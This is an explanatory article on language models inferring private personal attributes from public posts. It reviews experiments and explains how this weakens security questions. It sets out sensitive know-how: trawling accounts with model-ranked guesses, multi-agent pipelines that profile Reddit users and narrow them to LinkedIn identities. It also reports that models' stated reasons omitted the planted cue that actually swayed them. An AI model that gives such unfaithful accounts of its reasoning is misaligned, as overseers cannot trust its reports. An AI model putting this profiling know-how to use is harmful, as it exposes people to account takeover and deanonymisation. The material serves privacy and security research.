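# Language models inferring private personal attributes from public text, and what this means for security questions

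## What is a security question, and what does an attacker need in order to answer one?

A security question is a question a service asks about a personal fact to check who someone is. Examples are "In what city were you born?" and "What is your mother's maiden name?", which is probably the best known. The service compares the reply with the answer it has on record, called the security answer. The wider practice of checking identity by what a person knows about their own life or records is called knowledge-based authentication. Asking for a name and address just to find the right record does not count, according to the glossary entry *Knowledge-Based Verification (KBV)* from NIST, the US standards agency. The service asks security questions after it has found the record, to get some evidence that the right person is asking.

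Services use security questions when a password fails because the answers are facts people already know, such as the name of a first teacher. People tend to remember these facts even after they forget a password, which they had to memorize.

### Where people meet security questions

Services usually ask security questions for account recovery, which lets someone who has forgotten a password back into their account if they can give an answer such as the name of a pet or a favourite food. Google (2015) also described using the questions as an extra check when a login looks suspicious. When Schechter, Brush and Egelman studied webmail in *It's no secret* (2009), the four most popular providers, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo!, all relied on personal questions to reset passwords. Most other websites handle a forgotten password by sending a message to the user's mailbox, so anyone who could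 answer the mailbox's security question could also get into the user's accounts on those sites. The security blog Light Blue Touchpaper therefore argued, in *Evaluating statistical attacks on personal knowledge questions*, that most logins on the web were no more secure than a security question.

Clerks at a bank's call centre can't see the customer, so they ask questions to check who is calling. Banks have favoured much the same facts as webmail providers. *What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, Just and Matthews, 2010), which supplies much of the theory below, cites a collection of 216 questions from 11 financial institutions. About a third asked for a person's name and a fifth for the name of a place.

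Public agencies use the method too, including in newer services. GOV.UK One Login is the British government's shared account for more than 220 services, and over 16.6 million people have one. Users who cannot prove their identity with the app, perhaps because they have no photo ID to hand, can instead answer questions about such things as phone contracts, bank accounts, loans, mortgages and benefits. The government added questions drawn from benefit records in February 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *How GDS and DWP worked together to improve GOV.UK One Login* (2026). Applicants must also enter details from a document such as a passport, according to the help page *Using your GOV.UK One Login*, so an impostor would need more than the answers.

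The webmail question is static, meaning that the user registered the answer in advance. The One Login question is dynamic, so the service generates both the question and the answer from records, such as a past address or the size of a loan. The login-security company Duo uses the two words this way in *What is knowledge-based authentication (KBA)*. Dynamic questions suit new customers, who have not registered any answers yet. The credit bureau Equifax sells businesses a service that typically asks each applicant two to six such questions from a stock of 35.

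Britain's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes uses "static" and "dynamic" differently from Duo. *How to use authenticators to protect an online service (1.0) pre-release* (2026) defines a question as static if its answer never changes and dynamic if it does. A question about a childhood address, generated from a credit file, is therefore dynamic under Duo's definition but static under the Office's.

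The answer format also affects how easily an attacker can guess. Some services let users type an answer, and others offer a list of options. A list prevents honest users from misspelling the answer, but it also makes guessing easier for an impostor. With five options per question, an impostor who knows nothing has a one in five chance of answering one question correctly and a one in 625 chance of answering four in a row.

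### Four ways to get an answer

Leaving aside tricking the person into telling, an outsider has four routes to a security answer.

The easiest way to answer a security question is to guess a common answer. Many people have a mother whose maiden name was Smith, and many were born in the largest city of their country. The attacker needs a table of how common each answer is, but no knowledge of the account holder.

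Looking the fact up takes more work. The attacker has to know who the account holder is and then find a page or public record that gives the answer. Sometimes the attacker needs two records. For example, researchers have deduced mothers' maiden names in Texas by comparing birth and marriage records.

An attacker can also buy the answer. Data stolen from a company's database may be sold, and it can include the records that services use to make dynamic questions. Being discreet doesn't protect the account holder here, because a person who has never posted online still has a credit file.

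The remaining way to get an answer is to infer it. A personal attribute is a fact about a person, such as age, home city or occupation, and attribute inference means working one out from text that does not state it outright. For example, someone who calls a bread roll a "barm" and remembers being at primary school when the trams came back probably grew up in or near Manchester and was born in the 1980s, even though the text names neither a city nor a year. Attentive readers have always been able to make such inferences, and so can language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

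Inference is easy to confuse with memorisation. A model sometimes reproduces pieces of its training data, so if a web page in that data gave someone's birthplace, the model may repeat it without inferring anything. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sort privacy incidents partly by the model's role, distinguishing between a data store (memorisation), an inference engine, and a search engine that finds facts scattered over the web.

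Whether a model recalls personal details or infers them determines which remedies could work. Removing a person's details from the training data would prevent recall, but it would do little to stop a model from inferring them from a new post that someone gives it. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with protecting chats from direct leaks. At most 8% dealt with inference, search or leaks through autonomous agents.

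In one example of search, ChatGPT's deep research feature, which browses the web and compiles a report, found the name of someone's cat, a typical security answer. The name was written in a comment embedded in an HTML tag, part of the code behind a web page, where hardly any human reader would have looked. Finding it took search rather than inference, since the name was stated outright. One case doesn't show how often this works, but it does show that a fact can be public for years and still be hard to find.

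### Counting guesses

An attacker who looks up a fact usually finds one answer, while an attacker who guesses or infers it gets a list of candidates ranked by likelihood. How useful that list is depends on how many tries the service allows.

Suppose the attacker lists the possible answers from the most to the least probable and writes p1 for the probability of the top one, p2 for the next, and so on. The k-guess success rate is the chance that an attacker who may try k answers hits the right one:

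S_k = p1 + p2 + ... + pk

Bonneau and colleagues call the same quantity the marginal success rate.

Suppose a service asks its users for their city of birth, and 20% of them were born in the capital, 8% in the second most common city and 5% in the third. An attacker who knows nothing about a user tries these cities in order. Now suppose the attacker has read one user's posts and accurately estimates a 60% chance that this person was born in a particular city, 15% for another and 5% for a third.

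| Number of guesses (k) | S_k, knowing nothing about the user | S_k, after reading the user's posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The question, the user and the true answer are the same in both columns, so the columns differ only in the attacker's probabilities, which inference has changed. For comparison, three guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed with probability 0.0003.

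Bonneau and colleagues also convert the rate into bits, as log2(k/S_k), which gives the length of a random key that would protect the account equally well. With three guesses in the example, the question provides about 3.2 bits of protection against the ignorant attacker and 1.9 bits against the informed one.

An average measure of uncertainty, such as the Shannon entropy commonly used in information theory, can overstate how secure a question is because an attacker can give up on the hard cases. Bonneau and colleagues construct a set of answers in which one answer has a probability of one half and a vast number of very rare answers share the rest. Adding more rare answers raises the entropy without limit, but an attacker who tries the common answer once still gets into half the accounts.

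Limiting the number of guesses provides much of the protection. From public statistics on names, pets and places, Bonneau and colleagues estimated that three guesses per account would open roughly 1 in 80 accounts for most kinds of question, while a few thousand guesses per account would open the majority. One Login is stricter and does not let a user who makes a mistake in the answers try the method again, according to the government's help page *Proving your identity with GOV.UK One Login by answering security questions* (2023). This rule also locks out honest people who misremember an answer or whose credit file contains an error.

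Experiments on language models report top-k accuracy, a measure closely related to S_k. It is the share of cases in which the true value is among a model's k best guesses. If a model has a top-3 accuracy of 80% for birthplace, an attacker who follows its guesses should pass a birthplace question with three tries about 80% of the time, provided that users registered their true birthplaces. However, users often give untrue answers, as *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) found at Google. The service checks each guess against whatever the user typed at registration, so an attacker who submits the true birthplace of someone who registered "Atlantis" will fail.

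### One chosen person, or whoever is easiest

Some attackers want one particular account. In 2008 an intruder got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for the US vice-presidency, by answering her security questions. The questions were about her date of birth and where she had met her spouse, according to the slides that Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues prepared for *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. The press publishes such details about people that famous. For most people, the most likely attacker of this kind is somebody who knows them, which is why Schechter and colleagues asked their participants' acquaintances to guess the answers.

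Other attackers will take any account they can get. *What's in a Name?* calls them trawling attackers. They know nothing about the account holders, and they try the most common answers on each account before moving on to the next. A guess limit protects a user with an unusual answer well, but it protects the service as a whole much less, because it applies to each account separately and the attacker can keep switching accounts. In the invented example above, one guess at each of 10,000 accounts would open about 2,000 of them.

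The same paper states, "Targeted attacks are powerful but do not scale." This was a reasonable assumption in 2010, when a person had to spend time researching each stranger and only a few were worth the effort. A language model that reads posts and returns ranked guesses could weaken this assumption by letting an attacker trawl while using a separate list of guesses for each account.

Even rough knowledge of a person, such as their ethnicity or age, helps an attacker guess their answers. Using names from 269 million Facebook profiles, Bonneau and colleagues found that first names were easier to guess among people with common Spanish surnames, and concluded that knowing someone's ethnicity may roughly double the efficiency of a guessing attack. By their figures, three guesses at an American woman's first name succeed about 3% of the time if the attacker does not know her age, and about 8%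 if the attacker knows she was born in the 1950s.

The attacker also has to know whose posts to read. Many people write under pseudonyms, so the attacker may need to match a pseudonymous account to a named person or to another account, which is called account linking. Its success is measured by precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of all true matches that are found. An attacker who wants any accounts at all can accept low recall as long as precision is high, but an attacker after one particular person cannot, because that person may be among those missed.

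The answer to a security question only had to be something that few people knew and that others would find tedious to dig out. It did not have to be strictly secret, since a whole family knows the mother's maiden name and many neighbours may know the dog's name. The British guidance *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* goes further and rules out questions that can be answered from information in the public domain, such as a website that anyone can open. It is not obvious how this rule applies to a birthplace that no website states but that a model can infer from a few dozen public posts.

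If language models can cheaply infer facts that were merely obscure, those facts may no longer prove identity. That depends on how often a model's few best guesses include the answer on record, and on how much it costs to get those guesses for each additional stranger.

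## How does a language model work out a fact the writer never stated?

A language model infers facts about a writer from cues, which are details more common among some people than others, such as a local word, a price in pesos, the year someone left school, snow in July or a mention of grandchildren. The model's training text links such details to places, ages and ways of life. When someone gives the model a post and asks about its author, the model can use those links to combine the cues into ranked guesses, and it can give reasons if the user wants them.

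### A comment about a commute

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) at ETH Zurich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a comment in which someone complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The comment names no place, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne. Its stated reason was that a hook turn is "a traffic maneuver particularly used in Melbourne."

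Only the hook turn in the comment helps locate the writer, since every large city has commuters and nasty intersections. To make a hook turn, a driver waits on the left side of the road until the cross street's light changes, then turns right. Melbourne uses these turns to keep waiting cars off the tram tracks in the middle of the road, so text about hook turns tends to mention Melbourne, and a model trained on that text associates the two.

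A tourist could also write about a hook turn, but "commute" and "always" show that it is part of the writer's routine, so the writer probably lives in or near Melbourne now. The comment is much weaker evidence of where the writer was born, which a security question is more likely to ask about, because many people commute in a city they moved to as adults.

Staab and colleagues made up this comment to avoid exposing anyone, but they ran their main test on real comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They asked nine models for three ranked guesses at each of eight attributes, including location, birthplace, age and income. To check whether the models were recalling the comments from training, they gave most of the models the first part of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the real text. The close matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as famous jokes and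 web addresses, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the results.

The researchers labelled the profiles by hand and rated how hard each attribute was to work out, from 1 to 5. Their made-up sample texts show what makes an inference hard. In one, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, so the reader can work out the writer's age by subtraction. In a harder version, the writer remembers being in first grade at the time, so the reader also has to know how old first-graders are. Another writer mentions doing "obligatory RS" in Switzerland before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male.

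The labellers could use a search engine for the two hardest levels. Many level 4 cases required an obscure fact, such as where people drink a certain local drink, but less reasoning than level 3 cases. GPT-4 did better on level 4 than on level 3. A model may have already learned in training a fact that a human reader would need to look up.

### A second and a third cue

Few posts contain anything as distinctive as a hook turn. Weaker cues can make up for this if there are several of them, and Bayes' rule shows how they add up:

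P(place | cue) = P(cue | place) × P(place) / P(cue)

P(place) is the probability that the writer lives in a place before anyone considers the cue, and P(cue | place) is the chance that someone who lives there would write the cue. P(cue) is the same for every place, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose the writer of the hook-turn comment also complains about a packed tram in a second post and mentions a day off work for a horse race in a third. Melbourne has a public holiday for one every November. All the numbers below are invented.

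| | Melbourne | Another Australian city | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before reading | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Writers per 10,000 who would mention a hook turn | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Probability after the hook turn | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Writers per 10,000 who would mention a packed tram | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability after the tram | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| Writers per 10,000 who would mention a day off for a horse race | 100 | 10 | 10 |
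| Probability after the race | 97% | 1% | 2% |

The first update multiplies 1 by 100, 4 by 10 and 95 by 1, which gives 100, 40 and 95. These add up to 235, and 100 is 43% of that. Each later update works the same way, starting from the probabilities the previous one produced.

The tram alone would raise the probability of Melbourne from 1% to about 5%, and the race alone would raise it from 1% to about 9%. Together, without the hook turn, they would raise it to about 34%.

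The table overstates the final certainty because it treats the cues as independent. Melbourne has hook turns because it has trams, so people who mention hook turns are more likely than average to mention trams too, wherever they live. The tram post is therefore weaker evidence for Melbourne than the table shows.

Bayes' rule describes how to combine the evidence, but language models don't necessarily follow it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them what share of the texts were AI-written. Raw models, which have only learned to predict text, adjusted their odds by less than this information warranted. Most of the post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, adjusted them by more. Inferring a home city is a different task, but this result is a reason not to treat a model's "80% sure"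 as a calculated probability.

### What people write and how they write it

The hook turn is a content cue because it comes from what the writer talks about. Style cues come from how someone writes, including their spelling, grammar, word choice and formality. Many texts contain both. One of the sample texts from Staab and colleagues, a complaint about people who police seats on public transport, mentions hawker centres and once having been part of Malaysia. It also ends sentences with "la" and "leh", as many people in Singapore do. Someone hiding their home city could easily leave out the hawker centres but might not notice that they had written "leh".

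When a text's content and style suggest different answers, a model can follow the content. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) gave models English essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish, and asked them to identify each writer's native language from linguistic features alone, such as typical grammar mistakes. The researchers then added a misleading remark to the end of each essay. For example, a remark about starting the day with a quick espresso standing at the bar suggested that the writer was Italian.

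Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, scored 96.5 out of 100 on the original essays but only 31 with the misleading remark, despite instructions to ignore such hints. Random guessing among four languages would score about 25. Blanking out the names of people and places didn't help, because the espresso remark contains none.

A model's internal activity can strongly reflect a writer's style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a property from that activity. The probes distinguished wording associated with women from wording associated with men with an accuracy of 0.988. They identified the gender of the name at the end of the message with an accuracy of only 0.717, where guessing would give 0.5. A person who signs with a neutral name, or with none, may therefore remove the weaker of the two signals.

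### What author profiling used to require

Computer scientists were inferring personal attributes from text long before general language models existed, in a field called author profiling. They collected texts from people whose age or gender they knew, chose features to measure, such as how often each word occurs, and trained a classifier to predict that one attribute. To predict another attribute, they needed texts labeled with that attribute and usually another classifier.

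Labelled texts were scarce, and the main source, according to Staab and colleagues, was PAN, a yearly competition whose datasets covered one to three attributes, usually gender and age. PAN's 2018 contest supplied 3,000 English-language profiles of 100 tweets each, labelled by gender. The best system that used only the English text identified gender correctly 82% of the time. GPT-4, with no training on the task, was right 90% of the time on a sample of the same data, though the contestants' systems were tested on a different set.

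Staab and colleagues also compared the two approaches on US census records, which are tables rather than text. They trained a separate classifier for each of five attributes on about 100,000 records. GPT-4 had no such training but nearly matched the classifiers for birthplace, income and gender.

A general language model doesn't need a labelled dataset for each attribute, because its training text already contains many of the associations it would have learned from the labels. It doesn't need a separate classifier either, because the user can name the attribute in plain language. A user can ask about someone's first school without first finding thousands of people whose first school is on record, although the person's posts may contain too little for a good guess. But the user doesn't know how often the model is wrong about a new attribute, whereas someone who trains a classifier can measure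 its error rate on labelled examples held back for testing.

### Tracing an inference back to the posts

When a model infers a fact from dozens of posts, it is hard to tell which posts revealed it. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a program that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn each post into possible facts about the writer, such as "college student", and links between those facts. The program stores these in a network, called the personal knowledge graph, and records which post each fact or link came from.

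To infer an attribute, the program retrieves the relevant part of the network, and the model returns a value and the entries that support it. The program then looks up the posts behind those entries, so it doesn't rely on the model to cite them correctly. It traces an inference to whole posts, not to single sentences.

In one case from a set of synthetic profiles, the program inferred that the user had a low income, though no post said so. The user wrote in one post about counting every yuan spent on essentials, in another about juggling a job and college, and in a third about having little room for plants between studies and part-time gigs. Many people with comfortable incomes could have written any one of these. When the researchers deleted the three posts and rebuilt the network, the answer changed to a medium income. It stayed low when they deleted three random posts instead.

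Khan and colleagues repeated this test with 30 users from each of two datasets, choosing only attributes that the program had inferred correctly. In PANDORA, a dataset of real Reddit histories, a typical inference cited about 3% of a user's posts. After the researchers deleted the cited posts, 73% of the inferences were still correct, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, but the program could usually infer the attribute without them, probably because people repeat themselves and a long history contains other cues to the same fact.

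Khan and colleagues did not compare the network with a simpler system that retrieves and cites posts directly, so their study doesn't show that the network itself is useful.

### How inferences go wrong

Every likelihood in the Melbourne table is a stereotype, because it generalises about a group. Stereotypes can make a model more accurate on average but mislead it about people who don't fit them. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o guessed the gender of people who had reviewed their doctors. It guessed more accurately when the instructions told it to consider gender differences in emotional expression.

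Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested the opposite case, in which the youngest writer was the most formal. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness, and six models had to match each answer to its writer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 trials, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42. The study used only three texts, chosen because they contradict the stereotype that younger people write less formally, so it shows that this error happens but not how common it is.

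The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and three of the six tended to be more confident when they were wrong. An attacker with only a few tries per account would want to know which guesses to trust, but on this small test, relying on those three models' confidence would have tended to favor wrong guesses.

Models can also read too much into a single remark or attribute details about someone else to the writer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked people to check the attributes that a model had inferred from users' conversations with chatbots. They then had GPT-5.4 sort 1,225 doubtful attributes by cause. In 54% of these, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about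 the user, as when it inferred that a user who had asked for a fictional cover letter had five years of marketing experience.

The shares may differ for public posts, because these were chats, in which people often ask for help with invented material. The same mistakes are still possible with public posts. For example, a parent who writes about a daughter's first week at school in Leeds may live in Leeds without having grown up there.

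Irony may also cause errors. A model that took "As a millionaire, I naturally buy my coffee at the petrol station" literally would assign the writer a high income. But GPT-4o correctly identified sarcasm in the low-income case above, where the post contrasts counting yuan with the luxury of buying philosopher statues. This single synthetic example is weak evidence of how often irony misleads models.

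A correct inference can also be out of date. The person who was six at the moon landing was 50 in 2013 and 60 in 2023, so the model has to know when they wrote the post to work out their age. They may also have moved or married since. Khan and colleagues warn that the attributes recorded in their test data may no longer be accurate either, because they come from tags that users put beside their names. Facts about childhood don't change, so an old post about someone's first school is as useful to an attacker as a new one.

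### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Readers can easily check that hook turns are typical of Melbourne, but confirming that this fact led GPT-4 to its answer is much harder. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

Uluslu and colleagues had planted the misleading remark themselves and knew that it had changed the answers, so they could check whether the models' explanations mentioned it. The explanations consistently left it out. They pointed instead to linguistic features of the essay, and some relied on grammatical rules that don't exist. The researchers give no count, but the pattern is what one would expect if the explanations were after-the-fact justifications.

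A model's self-criticism is no more reliable. Lee told the models the right answers and asked what had led them to their choices. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models when Lee presented the texts without context.

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on its explanation, but it is easy to read too much into the results. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to look for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the internal activity of Llama 2. The probes were highly accurate, which suggested that the model forms a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) then showed that a simple classifier using only the wording of the conversations could do about as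 well. It scored 0.98 for age, the same as the probes, and 0.92 for gender, compared with 0.94 for the probes. The probes may therefore have picked up little more than the wording.

A model's answers also don't always reflect the information it holds internally. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a user states their socioeconomic status and then discusses neutral subjects with OLMo, an openly available model. At the end of the conversation, a probe could still identify the stated group 92% of the time, but the model named it only 7% of the time when asked directly. Laubrock found a similar gap in distinguishing human from AI writing, which probes could do well even where the models could not do it in their answers. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a post reveals nothing, since another model, or the same one after further training, might use the same cues better.

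An attacker doesn't need to know why the model made a guess, as long as the guess is correct. But someone who wants to delete the posts that reveal their birthplace needs to know which posts the model relied on, and its explanation may lead them to delete the wrong ones. It is safer to remove the suspected posts and run the inference again, as Khan and colleagues did.

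## How accurate are inferences from social media posts?

In an experiment by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 guessed personal attributes from Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right about 95% of the time. Several of the later studies below use this experiment as a comparison. The models it tested date from 2023, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The figures also exclude most of the facts that the models might have guessed, and nobody checked the "right" answers with the people who wrote the comments.

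### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues started with more than a billion Reddit posts from 2012 to early 2016. They kept only comments from 381 subreddits (topic forums) where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as those for particular cities, jobs or new parents. This left about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users. Labellers read randomly chosen profiles from this set and assembled a dataset of 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments. Most of the profiles had fewer than 4,000 characters of text, about a page or two.

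The labellers were authors on the paper, because the team did not want to pass personal data to outside workers. They filled in as many of the eight attributes as they could for each profile. They wrote free text for location, birthplace and occupation, and a number or range for age. They chose the rest from lists, with two options for sex, four for relationship status, five for income and six for education.

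The labellers also rated their certainty about each label from 1 to 5. The main results include only the 1,066 of 1,184 labels rated at least 3, which meant "quite certain". Unlike the models, the labellers could see which subreddit each comment came from and could search the web in hard cases. For 51 labels they needed to know the subreddit, such as one for Houston, but GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone.

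The hardness ratings show that some correct answers required no inference. At level 1, the writer states the fact outright, as in "I am 19 years old." At level 2, the fact follows almost directly, as when "my wife" implies that the writer is married. Higher levels take more reasoning or outside knowledge. Of the 1,066 labels, 303 were at level 1. For location, birthplace, age, occupation and income combined, GPT-4 was right on 85% of the level 1 labels and 69% of the level 5 labels, though there were only 13 labels at level 5.

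The nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the larger ones generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the labels right on its first guess, the largest version got 66%, and GPT-4 did best with 85.5%. The table breaks down GPT-4's result, with the counts of correct guesses calculated from the published accuracies and the numbers of labels.

| Attribute | Labels scored | Stated outright | Correct first guesses | Accuracy | Correct guesses as a share of all 520 profiles |
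|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 47 | 273 | 97.8% | 53% |
| Birthplace | 41 | 19 | 38 | 92.7% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 37 | 151 | 91.5% | 29% |
| Location | 232 | 71 | 200 | 86.2% | 38% |
| Age | 120 | 44 | 94 | 78.3% | 18% |
| Occupation | 74 | 43 | 53 | 71.6% | 10% |
| Education | 115 | 32 | 78 | 67.8% | 15% |
| Income | 40 | 10 | 25 | 62.5% | 5% |

Sex accounts for more than a quarter of the labels, and random guessing would get half of those right. Without those labels, GPT-4's first-guess accuracy drops from 85.5% to 81%. The three-guess figure is also inflated, because three guesses cover every answer to a two-option question and three of the four relationship statuses. On income, GPT-4 tended to rank "low" ahead of "none", and a second guess raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 87%.

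These accuracy figures also depend on the scoring rules. An age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. For places, "Ohio" did not count as correct if the label said "Cleveland, Ohio". But if the labeller could tell only that someone lived in the United Kingdom, "London, UK" counted as correct, whether or not the person lived in London. The 86% for location is therefore not the share of people whose city GPT-4 named correctly. The same goes for birthplace, and a security question that asks for a city of birth would not accept a country.

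### The labels are readers' conclusions

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so the experiment measured how often a model agreed with a careful human reader, not how often it was right.

When a model is scored against labels assigned by readers, errors in the labels can raise or lower its score. Suppose readers label the birthplaces of 100 writers and get 10 wrong. A model that gives the same answers as the readers will score 100% despite being right about only 90 people, while a model that is right about all 100 will score 90%. Label errors are most likely to inflate the score when the model and the readers rely on the same stereotype and make the same mistake.

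To check the labels, two labellers independently read about a quarter of the dataset. Where both were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. Seven of the disagreements were serious, and the rest were minor, such as "Boston" versus "Massachusetts". GPT-4's first guess was right for 92.7% of the 222 agreed labels. Some of its apparent errors may therefore have come from doubtful labels, although cases that two people agree on are probably also easier. This check would not detect mistakes that both labellers made.

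A better check uses answers that did not come from reading the text, such as the genders supplied with the PAN tweets. GPT-4 was 90% accurate on those, compared with 97.8% for sex on Reddit, so its error rate was over four times as high on the tweets. Tweets may be harder than Reddit comments, but the PAN test also counted every author, including those whose tweets contained few clues.

### Most facts had no label

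Eight attributes for each of 520 people would give 4,160 labels, but the labellers were sure enough to record only 1,066, about a quarter. If the comments gave no usable cue to someone's birthplace, the labeller left it blank, and the model's guess about it did not affect its score.

This particularly changes the meaning of the birthplace result. GPT-4 was right on 38 of 41 labels, but those 38 correct answers cover only 7% of the profiles. In 19 of the 41 cases, the writer had stated the birthplace outright. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on such labels runs from about 81% to 97%.

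The 7% is a minimum for these profiles, because GPT-4 may also have correctly guessed some birthplaces that the labellers left blank, and those guesses couldn't be scored. The share could be lower for Reddit users in general, because the labellers were instructed to collect profiles that contained personal information, and the pool came from subreddits where people tend to reveal it.

A low share matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into, but only if the model can identify which profiles contain a cue. The experiment did not test whether it can.

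### Invented people with known attributes

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit dataset private to protect the people in it. They released 525 synthetic examples instead, but each was an answer to a single question and did not read much like a forum discussion. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a larger replacement, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024).

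GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, each with all eight attributes and a writing style. Language models then wrote as these people in 103 discussion threads modelled on Reddit, with instructions to let their background show without stating the attributes. This produced 7,823 comments averaging 106 characters. GPT-4 and a human reader marked what each comment revealed, and the researchers combined the marks into labels for each person. 40 people asked to tell these comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

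The people in SynthPAI are invented, so readers' labels can be checked against their known attributes. The human labels matched the invented profiles 83% of the time. If readers of real comments make mistakes about as often, a sizeable share of the labels in the Reddit experiment were wrong. However, the Reddit labellers read different text, which was often more explicit.

The researchers then discarded the labels that did not match, which left 1,110. All the remaining labels are true, but the test no longer includes the cases where a person's comments misled the reader, and those comments may well mislead a model too. GPT-4 scored 76% on the remaining labels. If it had been wrong on every discarded label, its accuracy on the full set would have been roughly 63%.

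GPT-4 was the best of 18 models, closely followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Scores were about 10 percentage points lower than on the real Reddit profiles, but the models ranked in much the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop partly to real people sometimes giving their location, age and income in a single post, which the invented people avoid.

The dataset is useful for comparing models, methods and defences, because anyone can repeat a test on the same comments. It can't show how often real people give away a fact about themselves, since the comments were written under instructions to let the invented people's backgrounds show. It is also weak evidence that the cues are reliable. If one model relies on a stereotype to write as a nurse from Leeds, another model with the same stereotype may easily infer her job and city, even if real nurses there write differently.

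*Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how well people judge what their own text reveals, describes SynthPAI as the only public dataset for inferring personal attributes from text. It also describes the texts as paired with attributes that language models "can reliably infer". A high score on SynthPAI is therefore less surprising than the same score on posts by randomly chosen people.

### Agents that choose what to extract

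In both experiments, the researchers told the model which eight attributes to guess. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tested a system, AutoProfiler, that selects what to record about a person. It divides the work among four agents, which are language models with different instructions. One plans the work, one collects an account's public posts, one extracts personal attributes, and one resolves contradictions and duplicates. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Du and colleagues, appeared in July 2026.

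Du and colleagues used GPT-4 to infer the personal attributes of 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments in five months of 2024. It inferred an average of 86 attributes per user, including health conditions, relationships and experiences of crime. A long history reveals far more than the page or two of text in a typical profile from the 2023 experiment.

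To check for invented details, two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 of these attributes and counted one as correct only if both agreed. Every attribute that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence passed, and those ratings made up 98% of the total. But the researchers did not know the true answers for these users, so the perfect score shows only that two readers found the inferences convincing. The Reddit experiment had the same limitation. The score also measures only precision, so it does not show how many facts the system missed.

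The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who fitted the profiles of the ten most identifiable users. They narrowed the candidates to fewer than five for each user, and to a single person in one case. They did not contact any of the users, so nobody confirmed that the single candidate was the right person.

A second test used 220 Twitter accounts with known owners: the 100 most-followed individuals on the site, 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students. Names, places and numbers in the tweets were masked first. The results for the students are the most informative, because most of them had only a few hundred followers and the inferences could be checked against homepages and professional profiles. Of the attributes GPT-4 inferred, 90% were correct, compared with 91% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

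This is closer to verified truth than any of the Reddit results, but academic homepages tend to list degrees and jobs, not birthplaces or former schools. The celebrity results are less informative about ordinary people. Du and colleagues had GPT-4 judge from its own knowledge whether the inferred attributes fitted the celebrity. When asked to name the well-known public figure a profile described, GPT-4 succeeded 92% of the time, which it could not do for someone absent from its training data.

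### Do elaborate systems do better?

Du and colleagues also compared AutoProfiler on SynthPAI with the method from the 2023 experiment, which gives a model all of a person's text in a single prompt. With GPT-4, the single prompt averaged 78% across the eight attributes and AutoProfiler averaged 87%. With GPT-5, the averages were 80% and 90%. The newer model added only two or three points, while dividing the work among agents added about nine or ten.

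Khan and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested their own system, GraphProfiler, against the same two methods, all using GPT-4o. On 700 attributes of 269 people in SynthPAI, the single prompt scored 88.7%, AutoProfiler 88.3% and GraphProfiler 86.7%.

Different scoring may explain part of the discrepancy. Khan and colleagues accepted a place if it was correct at a coarser level, such as the right country, and an age range if it contained the true age. If the single prompt's errors were mostly near misses, this rule would have counted many of them as correct. Du and colleagues reran AutoProfiler whenever its answers fell outside the permitted categories. The two papers' scores therefore cannot be compared, even though both used SynthPAI.

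Khan and colleagues also tested the three methods on 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users from the PANDORA dataset. They used the age and sex in the users' own tags as labels, so the labels did not depend on a reader's conclusions. They filtered out comments that directly disclosed age or sex.

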